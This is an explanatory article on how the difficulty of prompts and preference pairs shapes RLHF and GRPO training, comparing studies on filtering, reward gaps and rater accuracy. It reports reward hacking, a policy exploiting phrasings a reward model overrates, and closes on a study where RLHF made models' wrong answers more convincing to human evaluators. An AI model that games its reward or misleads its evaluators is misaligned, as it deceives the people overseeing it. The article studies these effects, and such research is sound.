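Dividing by the standard deviation raises the totals to 8 for the evenly balanced prompt and 5.3 for the nearly solved one, so the nearly solved prompt gets about two-thirds as much weight instead of less than half. The Allen Institute for AI left out this step when it trained OLMo 3. Wang and colleagues explain that the division would have amplified the signal from questions that were too easy or too hard.

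Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters even more when a reward model supplies the scores, as in ordinary RLHF. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so groups with no signal are rare. But suppose four good answers score 2.00 and four others score 2.02. After division, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were −1 and 3. The algorithm then gives the same weight to a tiny difference that may only be the reward model's error. With a learned reward, an easy prompt can therefore do more harm than wasting time.

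### Filtering prompts by pass rate

Developers who use checkable rewards often estimate each prompt's pass rate and drop the prompts near 0% and 100%. For example, Motif Technologies reports in *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) that it had the model answer each mathematics problem five times just before reinforcement learning. It kept only the problems that the model answered correctly one to four times.

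Five attempts per problem give only a rough filter. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time has a 23% chance of producing at least one failure and being kept. A problem that it solves 10% of the time, and could learn a lot from, has a 59% chance of producing five failures and being removed.

Motif measured pass rates only once, but they change as the policy learns. A problem with a pass rate of 50% at the start might reach 95% halfway through. With eight answers per group, the share of that problem's groups with no signal would then have risen from under 1% to 66%. The policy would also have become able to solve some of the problems that the filter removed as impossible.

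Wu and colleagues compared GRESO, which updates its choice of prompts using the rewards from earlier visits to each prompt, with a filter applied once before training. Both methods generated the same number of answers. A third method, dynamic sampling, generates a full group of answers for each prompt, discards the groups with no signal, and continues until the batch is full. It generated 1.5 to 2.3 times as many answers as the other two. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

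| Model trained | Filter applied once | GRESO | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 46.9 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.5 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.6 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

The one-time filter came last on all five models. The gap on the first model is small enough to be chance, but the other gaps range from 3.5 to 9.4 points. The researchers also gave the one-time filter an advantage by running it with two sets of settings and reporting the better result. The methods differ in other ways besides how often they update, so staleness may not explain the whole gap. All these results come from mathematics with checkable answers, and a filter on open-ended requests might behave differently.

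Dynamic sampling is the most direct way to keep up with the policy. OLMo 3 and Mistral's reasoning model Magistral both use versions of it. It requires more sampling as the policy improves, because at a 95% pass rate only about one in three groups of eight responses has any signal. But it barely changes what the policy learns, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update. Replacing them makes each step larger without changing its average direction.

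Other methods try to predict which prompts will be useful before generating any answers. Wu and colleagues' method, HIVE, lowers a prompt's chance of selection each time its group has no signal again, though never to zero. It then runs the current policy over the text of the remaining prompts and keeps the half where the policy is least certain about the next word. This check takes 0.82 seconds per step, compared with 147 seconds for generating answers. HIVE scored about as well as dynamic sampling while generating 38% to 70% fewer answers.

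AdaRFT, another method in the survey by Wang and colleagues, has a reference model rate each prompt's difficulty once, then trains on the prompts closest to a target difficulty. The target rises when the policy succeeds on more than about half of its current batch and falls when it succeeds on less. This keeps the overall difficulty about right, but it will misjudge prompts that are hard for the reference model and easy for the policy.

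Skipping easy prompts in advance loses training signal that dynamic sampling keeps. At a pass rate of 95%, 34% of groups of eight responses still contain a failure, and the policy could learn from those groups to avoid it. If such prompts make up 40% of what users send, the remaining failures affect 2% of all requests. A filter that removes these prompts gives them no weight in training, however common they are. Gholipour and colleagues add that after a developer permanently removes a prompt, nobody will notice if the policy gets worse at it. They also point out that good benchmark scores after filtering don't show that the policy is still optimizing its original objective.

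### How developers responded as their models improved

Tasks also become easier as the model improves in RLHF projects that use human raters, and Llama 2 is the best-documented case. Meta collected preference data in 14 weekly batches and periodically switched to better models to generate the answers. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or unsure rose dramatically over the batches, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. They attribute this to the improving models, which left raters increasingly choosing between two equally good answers. The batches also grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last, so Meta collected the most judgements when they were hardest to make.

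Meta had tried to prevent ties by drawing the two answers from different versions of the model and varying the randomness used to generate them. It also asked raters to start with relatively simple prompts and move towards more complex ones. To check whether they did, the researchers scored answers to each batch's prompts with a single reward model, and the scores fell from batch to batch. Scores for different prompts aren't always comparable, but Meta had some reason to trust these because they generally rose with people's quality ratings of individual answers.

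The share of near-ties rose even though the prompts were apparently getting harder. Perhaps it would have risen faster with easy prompts, or perhaps the harder prompts produced more pairs of equally flawed answers. Meta didn't run a parallel group of raters who kept to simple prompts, so the data can't show whether either explanation is right. Meta also kept adding raters, and new raters may use the scale differently.

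Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and made the prompts more complex after each one, targeting areas where the model was still weak. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites the length of the prompts and answers as a sign that the tasks were more complex than Llama 2's. The average prompt grew from 31 to 45 tokens (words or parts of words). Length is weak evidence, though, since a long request can be simple and an unsolved problem can fit on one line. When choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning, Meta also used Llama 3 to count the intentions in each prompt and to rate the difficulty of each conversation on a three-point scale. Controlled experiments are needed to show whether harder tasks produce better models.

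Meta also discarded close pairs. For both the reward model and DPO, it kept only pairs in which the rater had marked the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". Anthropic had used a milder rule in 2022, leaving out only comparisons with the weakest preference raters could select. These rules remove the judgements most exposed to bias and careless clicking, but they also remove evidence that two answers are equally good. A reward model needs that evidence to correct any tendency to overvalue length or some other superficial feature. The developer has already paid for the discarded judgements, so if raters keep writing easy prompts, it spends a growing share of its budget on unused data.

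Filtering for quality can also accidentally skew a dataset towards easy tasks. For supervised fine-tuning on code, Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade each answer for correctness and style, and at first kept only those with perfect marks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that benchmark scores then fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest coding prompts until they passed, which kept those prompts in the training set. Keeping only raters' confident judgements can cause a similar skew if the raters struggle with hard tasks.

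## Experiments on how hard the training tasks should be

Several research groups have compared models trained on harder and easier data. Some found that hard data worked best, while others improved their models by removing it. The studies measure difficulty in different ways, and in most of them software rather than people judged the answers.

### Choosing prompts by how well the policy answers them

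Xiao and colleagues found that training on easy prompts worked better than training on hard ones. They ranked about 61,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset by difficulty, using the mean-reward measure described earlier. For training, the policy wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a preference pair. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 requests on which a language model judges whether the policy's answer beats a reference answer. The table shows win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

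| Training prompts | Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.1 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2 | 26.0 | 34.3 |
| Same number of easier prompts | 29.5 | 28.6 | 34.8 |
| Full dataset | 34.4 | 29.2 | not tested |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 27.9 | not tested |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 31.4 | not tested |

Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts improved the first two models, but less than training on the same number of easier prompts. Removing the hardest quarter from the full dataset raised their scores slightly, and training on only the easiest 30% raised them further. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since Tulu's scores ranged from 28.2 to 30.8 across three random samples of easier prompts.

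If a policy answers a hard prompt badly every time, even the preferred answer in the pair will be bad. To test whether this was the problem, Xiao and colleagues chose the preferred answers to hard prompts from 20 samples instead of five, and in another experiment took them from a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither change improved noticeably on Tulu's score of 34.4 with the full dataset, and one version with the larger model's answers scored only 26.1. Training on easy prompts before hard ones didn't help either. They concluded that the models lacked the capacity to learn from hard prompts. But capacity can't simply mean size, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is as large as Tulu and learned about equally well from easy and hard prompts. It was a better model before this training, so the "hard" prompts may have been easier for it.

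Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) got the opposite result in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using much larger models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. They began with a million prompts and collected five million more, mainly from open sources. Adding all the new prompts did not change the smaller model's score of 37.7.

To find out why, the researchers used a reward model that compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For other tasks, it was the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. A score of 0.5 meant the two answers were equally good, and the policy's answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored higher. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references. The policy had learned phrasings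 that the reward model overrated, a problem called reward hacking, which was most severe in the answers with the highest scores.

Their selection method, Pre-PPO, adjusts scores for differences between domains, then keeps the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million. The researchers combined it with a schedule that put coding and mathematics first. Together, they raised both models' overall scores by 1.1 points on the first test set. On a harder test set, the smaller model gained 1.2 points and the larger model 1.4. In a human evaluation, the larger model's score rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Most of the larger model's gain on the harder test set came from the choice of prompts. Pre-PPO alone raised its score from 34.0 to 35.1, and the schedule added 0.3.

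Performance fell when Shen and colleagues kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%. Also testing a random 10% would separate the effect of choosing low-scoring prompts from the effect of adding fewer prompts.

Shen and colleagues describe the low-scoring prompts as both more challenging and less open to reward hacking. Their follow-up suggests that resistance to reward hacking mattered more than difficulty. Performance improved slightly when they put back the high-scoring mathematics and logic prompts, which were easy by the study's measure but had correct answers to check against. The harm seems to have come from creative writing and role-play prompts, where the reward model was easier to exploit.

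The score is also a poor measure of difficulty on open-ended tasks. A policy that always writes equally good poems will score about 0.5, because each poem only matches its best one. Xiao and colleagues would call that prompt easy, but Pre-PPO might well keep it as one of the hardest, since about 90% of the new prompts scored higher.

### Aiming for a 50% chance of success

Mathematics problems with checkable answers avoid most of the trouble with reward models. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt selection on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At each step, a filter predicted the policy's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems. The policy then trained on the six with predictions closest to 50%, plus two others chosen at random. The baseline was ordinary GRPO with the same budget of generated tokens.

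The filter raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over more than 50 runs each. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems. Picking eight of the 24 candidates at random didn't reproduce the gains, so the gains came from which problems the filter chose. Filtering by the difficulty levels that come with the problems didn't help either, which suggests that a fixed difficulty label can't replace checking what the current policy can do.

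The candidates' average predicted success was a better guide to whether the filter would help than the increase in groups of answers with mixed rewards. The filter helped significantly in four of the five settings where that average was below 50%, and in none of the seven others. The usual argument for such a filter is that it avoids groups with identical rewards, but it increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate, including those where accuracy didn't improve.

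This pattern makes sense because the filter favours problems of medium difficulty. It selects easier problems than a random draw would when most candidates are too hard, and harder ones when most are easy. In these experiments, only the move towards easier problems helped.

Singh and colleagues noticed the pattern after looking at five settings, so they wrote down predictions before running six more tests.

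| Test | Average predicted success | Prediction | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, hardest problems only | 0.39 | Filter helps | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | Filter helps | +0.4, not significant |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | No gain | −0.4, not significant |
| Qwen3-0.6B, easiest problems only | 0.79 | No gain | Effect 3.0 lower than on harder problems |
| Qwen3-0.6B, filter aimed at 25% success | 0.42 | Worse than aiming at 50% | 2.8 lower |
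| Qwen2.5-1.5B, filter aimed at 25% success | 0.40 | Worse than aiming at 50% | 1.0 lower |

Five of the six predictions held. The one that failed was for Llama-3.2-1B, the only model outside the Qwen family that was expected to gain, so the benefit may not extend to other models. The last two tests are the most informative because they changed only the filter's target. When the filter chose problems harder than the average candidate, the gain disappeared.

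The gain also came mostly from faster early learning. In a longer run on Qwen3-0.6B, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when the token budget doubled. On both models that the filter had improved, ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate scored within half a point of the filter. Other studies of data selection could have the same weakness, because a baseline that learns too slowly makes any method that speeds up early learning look better.

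### Choosing pairs by the gap between the answers

Other studies select preference pairs instead of prompts. The theory of information per judgement gives reasons to collect both close and clear pairs, but most of the experiments favour clear ones.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, which people labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model, calculated the absolute gap between the two scores in each pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the new reward models led to better policies, even though they were trained on less data. The approach also worked with DPO.

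The researchers explain this by comparing two losses, one calculated from a single label and the other from the true preference rate p. If the label names the better answer, the losses for one pair differ by

(1 − p) × gap

Lin and colleagues conclude that the error is smallest when p is high and varies little. But their derivation averages the two factors separately, which treats them as unrelated, and in the Bradley-Terry model a larger gap means a larger p. Without the separate averaging, the error is zero for an exact tie, rises to about 0.28 at a gap of 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at a gap of 4. The error is therefore largest for moderately clear pairs, so the formula gives no reason to discard near-ties.

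A relabelling test gives better support. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the pairs 12 times each. On the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time. On the fifth with the smallest gaps, it agreed less than half the time. Many of those labels may therefore be wrong, though GPT-4 may also have misjudged the pairs. *Less is More* (2025) also selects pairs with large gaps to limit the damage from noisy data in DPO. It combines gaps from external reward models with the policy's own implicit gap.

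A reward model can misjudge which pairs are close, so these studies can't fully separate the effect of closeness from the effect of the model's errors. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, addressed this by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. Pairs with larger score gaps consistently gave better results in reward modelling, DPO and GRPO, especially for small base models. This advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched or beat training on all of them. This is the cleanest evidence for using pairs with large gaps, although real people's preferences may be less consistent than an oracle's.

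### Two methods that keep opposite ends of the same ranking

The two studies that conflict most sharply both use DPO's implicit reward, the change in an answer's log-probability. The implicit gap is the reward of the answer labelled as preferred minus the reward of the rejected one. A negative gap means that the implicit reward ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the label.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of a pair by its validation loss, which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit gap in place of a reward model's gap. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated each model's loss on the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the results for each pair. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of −2 gives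 2.13. A pair is difficult if a model trained on similar data would still prefer the answer labelled as worse.

Gao and colleagues improved four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets by removing the most difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, keeping the easiest half raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Larger models could use more of the difficult data. On the other dataset, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

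Gao and colleagues argue that the discarded pairs are too difficult for the model, and not necessarily mislabelled. They reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% and saw no improvement. But reversing every label helps only if more than half are wrong; if 30% are wrong, 70% will be wrong after the reversal. A more selective test used a reward model to choose which labels to reverse, and the gains were under one point.

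The examples in the paper suggest that pairs are difficult for different reasons. Some pairs of medium difficulty involve long sums or translation from Japanese to Filipino, and their labels are correct. In one of the most difficult pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short text about a ferry trip. The rejected answer only adds the punctuation, while the preferred answer also describes the ferry route at length. A model that disagrees with this label may still have understood the task.

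Discarding difficult pairs can also harm skills that the benchmark hardly tests. After training on the easiest half of the pairs, Mistral-7B scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. Training on the easiest 60% instead raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models showed much smaller drops or none.

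In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) did the reverse and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps. They calculated the gaps with an existing model based on Llama 3, then used the selected pairs to train a reward model with 2 billion parameters and a policy with 8 billion. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, both in percent.

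| Dataset | Labels from | Accuracy: smallest gaps | Random 10% | Full dataset | Win rate: smallest gaps | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | Software | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Software | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | Software | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

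The smallest-gap pairs beat a random 10% in all eight comparisons. Compared with the full dataset, they gave similar or better results for the policy, but slightly worse results for the reward model on three of the four datasets. There was also a large loss on Skywork that the overall accuracy doesn't show. Accuracy on reasoning questions was 61.4% with the selected pairs and 83.5% with all pairs.

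Qi and colleagues justify their choice by noting that DPO's training signal is strong when the gap is near zero. However, they rank pairs by the signed gap, so large negative gaps come first. If the selecting model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every pair in the chosen 10% has a negative gap, and the method selects apparent mistakes rather than near-ties. That much disagreement seems likely, since even Meta's reward model for Llama 2 disagreed with its raters on about 37% of helpfulness comparisons.

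Validation loss rises as the signed gap falls, so these are the same kind of pairs that Gao and colleagues discard. The two studies keep opposite ends of the ranking, and both report improvements on UltraFeedback.

### Easy prompts with consistent answers

A method from Meta combines both kinds of difficulty. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, assumed that unclear prompts lead to answers that are poor on average and vary widely. Their filter, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), keeps a prompt only if its preference pair meets three conditions:

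- the rejected answer's reward is above a threshold
- the rejected answer's length is above a threshold
- the gap in reward between the two answers is below a threshold

The researchers tried thresholds such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measure and chose the combination that worked best. They applied the filter to about 190,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst.

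Compared with DPO on the unfiltered prompts, RIP raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 9.4 points, to 57.8%. It also added 8.7 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding requests, and 9.9 on WildBench, which uses real users' requests. A 70-billion-parameter model gained more on Arena-Hard, rising from 67.5 to 82.9, but 67.5 is its score before any of this training, so the gain combines the effects of DPO and the filter. RIP also helped on HelpSteer2, a smaller dataset in which people had scored the answers.

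The prompts that RIP keeps are easy in Xiao and colleagues' sense, because even the worst of 64 answers scores well. The gap between the best and worst answers is small only compared with other best-to-worst gaps, so RIP may not prefer hard pairs, as it first appears to. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best and worst of 64 answers are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random answers. A prompt with half the usual spread would still have a best-to-worst gap about twice as large as the gap between two random answers to an ordinary prompt. RIP might therefore discard the most extreme gaps and still keep pairs that other studies would call clear.

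Some of the improvement probably has little to do with difficulty. WildChat contains nonsense and messages with no clear request. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 analyse the filter's effect and found that the filter removed noisy, ambiguous and unsafe prompts. A developer whose raters write clear prompts might gain less from the filter.

### What explains the conflict

The table sorts the main results by what each study called difficult.

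| Study | What counts as difficult | Who or what judged the answers | Model size (parameters) | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Prompt: low mean reward | Reward model | 7–8 billion | Easier prompts, except on one stronger model |
| Shen and colleagues | Prompt: low score against a reference answer | Reward model and automatic checkers | 25 and 150 billion | Harder prompts |
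| Singh and colleagues | Prompt: low predicted success | Automatic checker | 0.6–4 billion | Medium prompts, when most candidates were hard |
| Yu and colleagues | Both: poor rejected answer (prompt), small gap (pair) | Reward model, language model or people | 8 and 70 billion | Easier prompts with smaller gaps |
| Lin and colleagues | Pair: small absolute gap | People | 3–7 billion | Easier pairs |
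| Wibisono and colleagues | Pair: small gap according to an oracle | Oracle reward model | Several sizes | Easier pairs, especially for small models |
| Gao and colleagues | Pair: low or negative implicit gap | Mostly language models | 3–14 billion | Easier pairs |
| Qi and colleagues | Pair: low or negative implicit gap | People for one dataset, software for three | 2 and 8 billion | Harder pairs |

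Considering prompts and pairs separately resolves some of the conflict. For example, RIP's selection of small gaps is consistent with the finding by Xiao and colleagues that easy prompts work best, because the answers to an easy prompt can have a small gap between them. But results still conflict within each category.

The remaining conflict over prompts is mostly about measurement. Low Pre-PPO scores identify prompts on which the reward model is hard to fool, which is not the same as prompts with a low mean reward. The results of Xiao and colleagues and Singh and colleagues are also compatible, even though one study favours the easiest prompts and the other favours a 50% success rate. An easy open-ended prompt still produces a usable pair, because a reward model can nearly always find a best and a worst answer among five good ones, whereas a mathematics problem that the policy always solves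 produces no signal.

Model strength explains another part. Gao and colleagues found that larger models benefited from more of the difficult pairs. In the oracle experiments, the advantage of easy pairs was greatest for small models. Shen and colleagues, who succeeded with harder prompts, used larger models than most of the others in the table, but this comparison is weak because their study also used different rewards and a different training algorithm. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* provides more direct evidence. It estimated the effect of individual pairs on different models and found that a pair that helped one model could harm another.

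This does not necessarily conflict with evidence that models largely agree on which data is difficult, such as Qi and colleagues' finding that selecting pairs with three different model families gave similar results. Two models can rank the pairs in the same order of difficulty and still differ in how hard a pair can be before it stops being useful for training.

For pairs, it also matters which model measures the gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, point out that a reward model's gap and the policy's implicit gap can lead to contradictory judgements of the same pair. Suppose a reward model scores one answer far above the other, but the policy hasn't yet learned to prefer it. Lin and colleagues' method would keep this pair because the reward model's gap is large, and a method that looks for small implicit gaps would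 keep it too. The label is probably right, and the policy still has something to learn from the pair. Huang and colleagues propose a measure that combines the two gaps to find such pairs.

That doesn't settle the disagreement between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, who both use the implicit gap. Qi and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' method and found it did worse than their own, but they kept only 10% of the pairs, far less than the 50% to 81% that Gao and colleagues recommend. They also describe the method as selecting pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match the published procedure, so they may not have reproduced it faithfully.

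The model used to compute the implicit gap could also matter. Gao and colleagues trained their scoring models on the other half of the same dataset, so a pair with a large loss often breaks the dataset's own pattern, as a mislabelled pair would. Qi and colleagues used a model trained elsewhere. If its score conflicts with a label, the label may be wrong, or it may reflect a preference the model never learned. Testing this would require scoring the same data with both kinds of model and training the same policy on each selection.

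We also can't use the published scores to decide between them. Xiao et al. and Qi et al. both started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, but Xiao et al. report an initial win rate of 18.1% and Qi et al. report 2.6%. Their evaluations must have differed in some important way, so only comparisons within each study mean much.

Answer length complicates those comparisons too. RIP selects prompts with long rejected answers, and the pairs that Qi and colleagues selected from Skywork were about 7% longer than average. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Tulu's answers were about 40% longer after training on easier prompts than on the hardest quarter. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, and the benchmark's length adjustment may not remove all of this bias. Methods that select opposite kinds of data could therefore both score higher partly because their models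 write longer answers.

The evidence from human judgements is limited and mixed. Lin and colleagues found that clear pairs were better. But in Qi and colleagues' study, training on the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps in SHP, the human-labelled dataset, worked as well as training on the full dataset. RIP improved results on HelpSteer2 by keeping easy prompts with small gaps.

All these studies also selected from existing prompts, and the pair-based methods needed answers and labels before they could choose. A developer can use these methods to decide which data to keep after paying for it. None of the studies had raters write easier and harder prompts on the same budget and then compared the resulting models, so it is still unclear how hard a developer should ask raters to make their tasks.

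## Tasks that raters cannot judge well

A task can suit the policy but be too hard for the person judging the answers. This limits how difficult a developer can usefully make tasks when people supply the training signal.

A reward model can learn more about correctness from easier problems if raters judge them more accurately. Suppose a policy succeeds on half of its attempts at a certain kind of proof. Half of all pairs then contain one right and one wrong answer, the largest share possible. If raters can barely follow the proofs and pick the right answer only 60% of the time, 100 pairs produce 30 correct labels and 20 incorrect ones, a net gain of 10. On easier problems with a pass rate of 80%, only 32 pairs in 100 contain one right and one wrong answer. But if raters judge 90% of those correctly, they produce about 29 correct labels and 3 incorrect ones, a net gain of 26.

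Extra raters help only if their mistakes are random. A majority of three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time is right 65% of the time. If a persuasive wrong answer lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

### What agreement scores measure

Developers often check raters by comparing their labels with each other's, or with "golden" labels that researchers have prepared. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found these checks hard to apply to open-ended conversations, partly because workers who raised difficult topics tended to score lower. They also kept updating the models, so the comparisons changed from week to week. They considered scoring workers on their reviews of other people's conversations, but those scores didn't match the researchers' own spot-checks of the workers' writing.

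A developer who dismissed workers with low scores could lose the better judges. In an invented example, ten workers write 100 prompts each, and a trusted reviewer checks their choices. Six of the workers agree with the reviewer on 80% of simple prompts and 60% of hard ones. The other four agree on 85% and 65%, but their overall scores could still be lower because they write mostly hard prompts.

| Workers | Simple prompts | Hard prompts | Overall agreement |
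|---|---|---|---|
| Six weaker judges | 90 each | 10 each | 78% |
| Four better judges | 30 each | 70 each | 71% |

A cutoff of 75% removes the four better judges. Hard prompts fall from 34% of the pool to 10%, while average agreement rises from about 75% to 78%, so the developer might think quality had improved. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The developer could avoid it by comparing workers only on prompts of similar difficulty, or by having everyone judge the same prompts.

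Anthropic didn't filter workers by agreement. Its figure of about 63% comes from roughly 320 comparisons that both researchers and workers judged. If two people are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 63% would then mean that each person is right about 75% of the time, and OpenAI's rate of 72.6% would mean about 84%. These conversions are rough, because many comparisons have no right answer, and people who share a bias can agree and both be wrong. The two rates also measure different things, because OpenAI compared trained raters with each other. Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 comparisons were unusually hard, since their reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

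### Judging other people's requests

OpenAI's raters had to infer what customers wanted without ever having met them, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a customer might have meant something else. Someone who asks how to regain enthusiasm for a career might want encouragement or permission to quit. Agreement scores can't detect this problem, because several raters can misread a prompt in the same way. OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, partly because the raters had to speculate too much about how customers would use the answer.

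Skipping the least clear prompts spared raters from guessing. But real users send unclear prompts too, and leaving them out deprives the reward model of direct evidence about how to respond to them, including when to ask a clarifying question.

Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own requests, so they knew what they had meant and could ask a follow-up question if a reply missed the point. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer. Anthropic's instructions warned that the model often invented websites, yet workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. A second opinion is also harder to get, because the second rater didn't write the request. Some of the disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and workers may have come from researchers misunderstanding a request.

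With OpenAI's arrangement, a developer can use real customers' requests, collect several opinions on each, and send a medical question to a doctor. Anthropic's gives the developer better evidence of what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, but depends on that person's knowledge. Neither company tested both arrangements on the same prompts, so their results don't show which produces better labels. The choice probably depends on the task. People may be the best judges of a birthday poem they asked for, but probably not of an answer to their question about drug interactions.

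### Rater errors on harder tasks

Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure rater error directly. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) had people judge model answers in five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science, and transformations of information such as rearranging a schedule. They estimated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought an average person would be to fail. Participants, mostly non-experts, then marked answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure.

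People recognized the hard questions but were no more likely to reject answers to them, even though the models made more mistakes on them. According to Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, but Zhou and colleagues found almost no other difficulty range where this error was rare enough to be safe.

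The anagrams show that a task can be hard to solve but easy to judge. One of them, "elmtweoascnednkg", has a difficulty of about 97. Most people would struggle to find "acknowledgements", but anyone can check it by crossing off the letters. A rater without a map, however, can't easily check which city within 39 km of Akil is the most populated. When developers ask for harder prompts, they could specify ones whose answers are easy to check.

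People's ability to answer questions themselves falls even more sharply. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited over 420 people online. Individual accuracy was 79.8% on a set of short factual questions, 38.3% on graduate-level science questions and 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Someone who can't answer a question often has to judge a model's answer by how convincing it looks, although these figures don't measure how well the same people would judge answers.

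An answer's appearance is an unreliable guide to its quality. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators tended to rate dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Reward models can learn similar habits. An Anthropic reward model scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections far above a reply admitting ignorance. Researchers had written both replies, so the replies may have differed from the model-written answers in its training data.

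### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

If raters reward answers that merely look right, the policy can learn to write more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge answers that two 7-billion-parameter models gave before and after reinforcement learning.

One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

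The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

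| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

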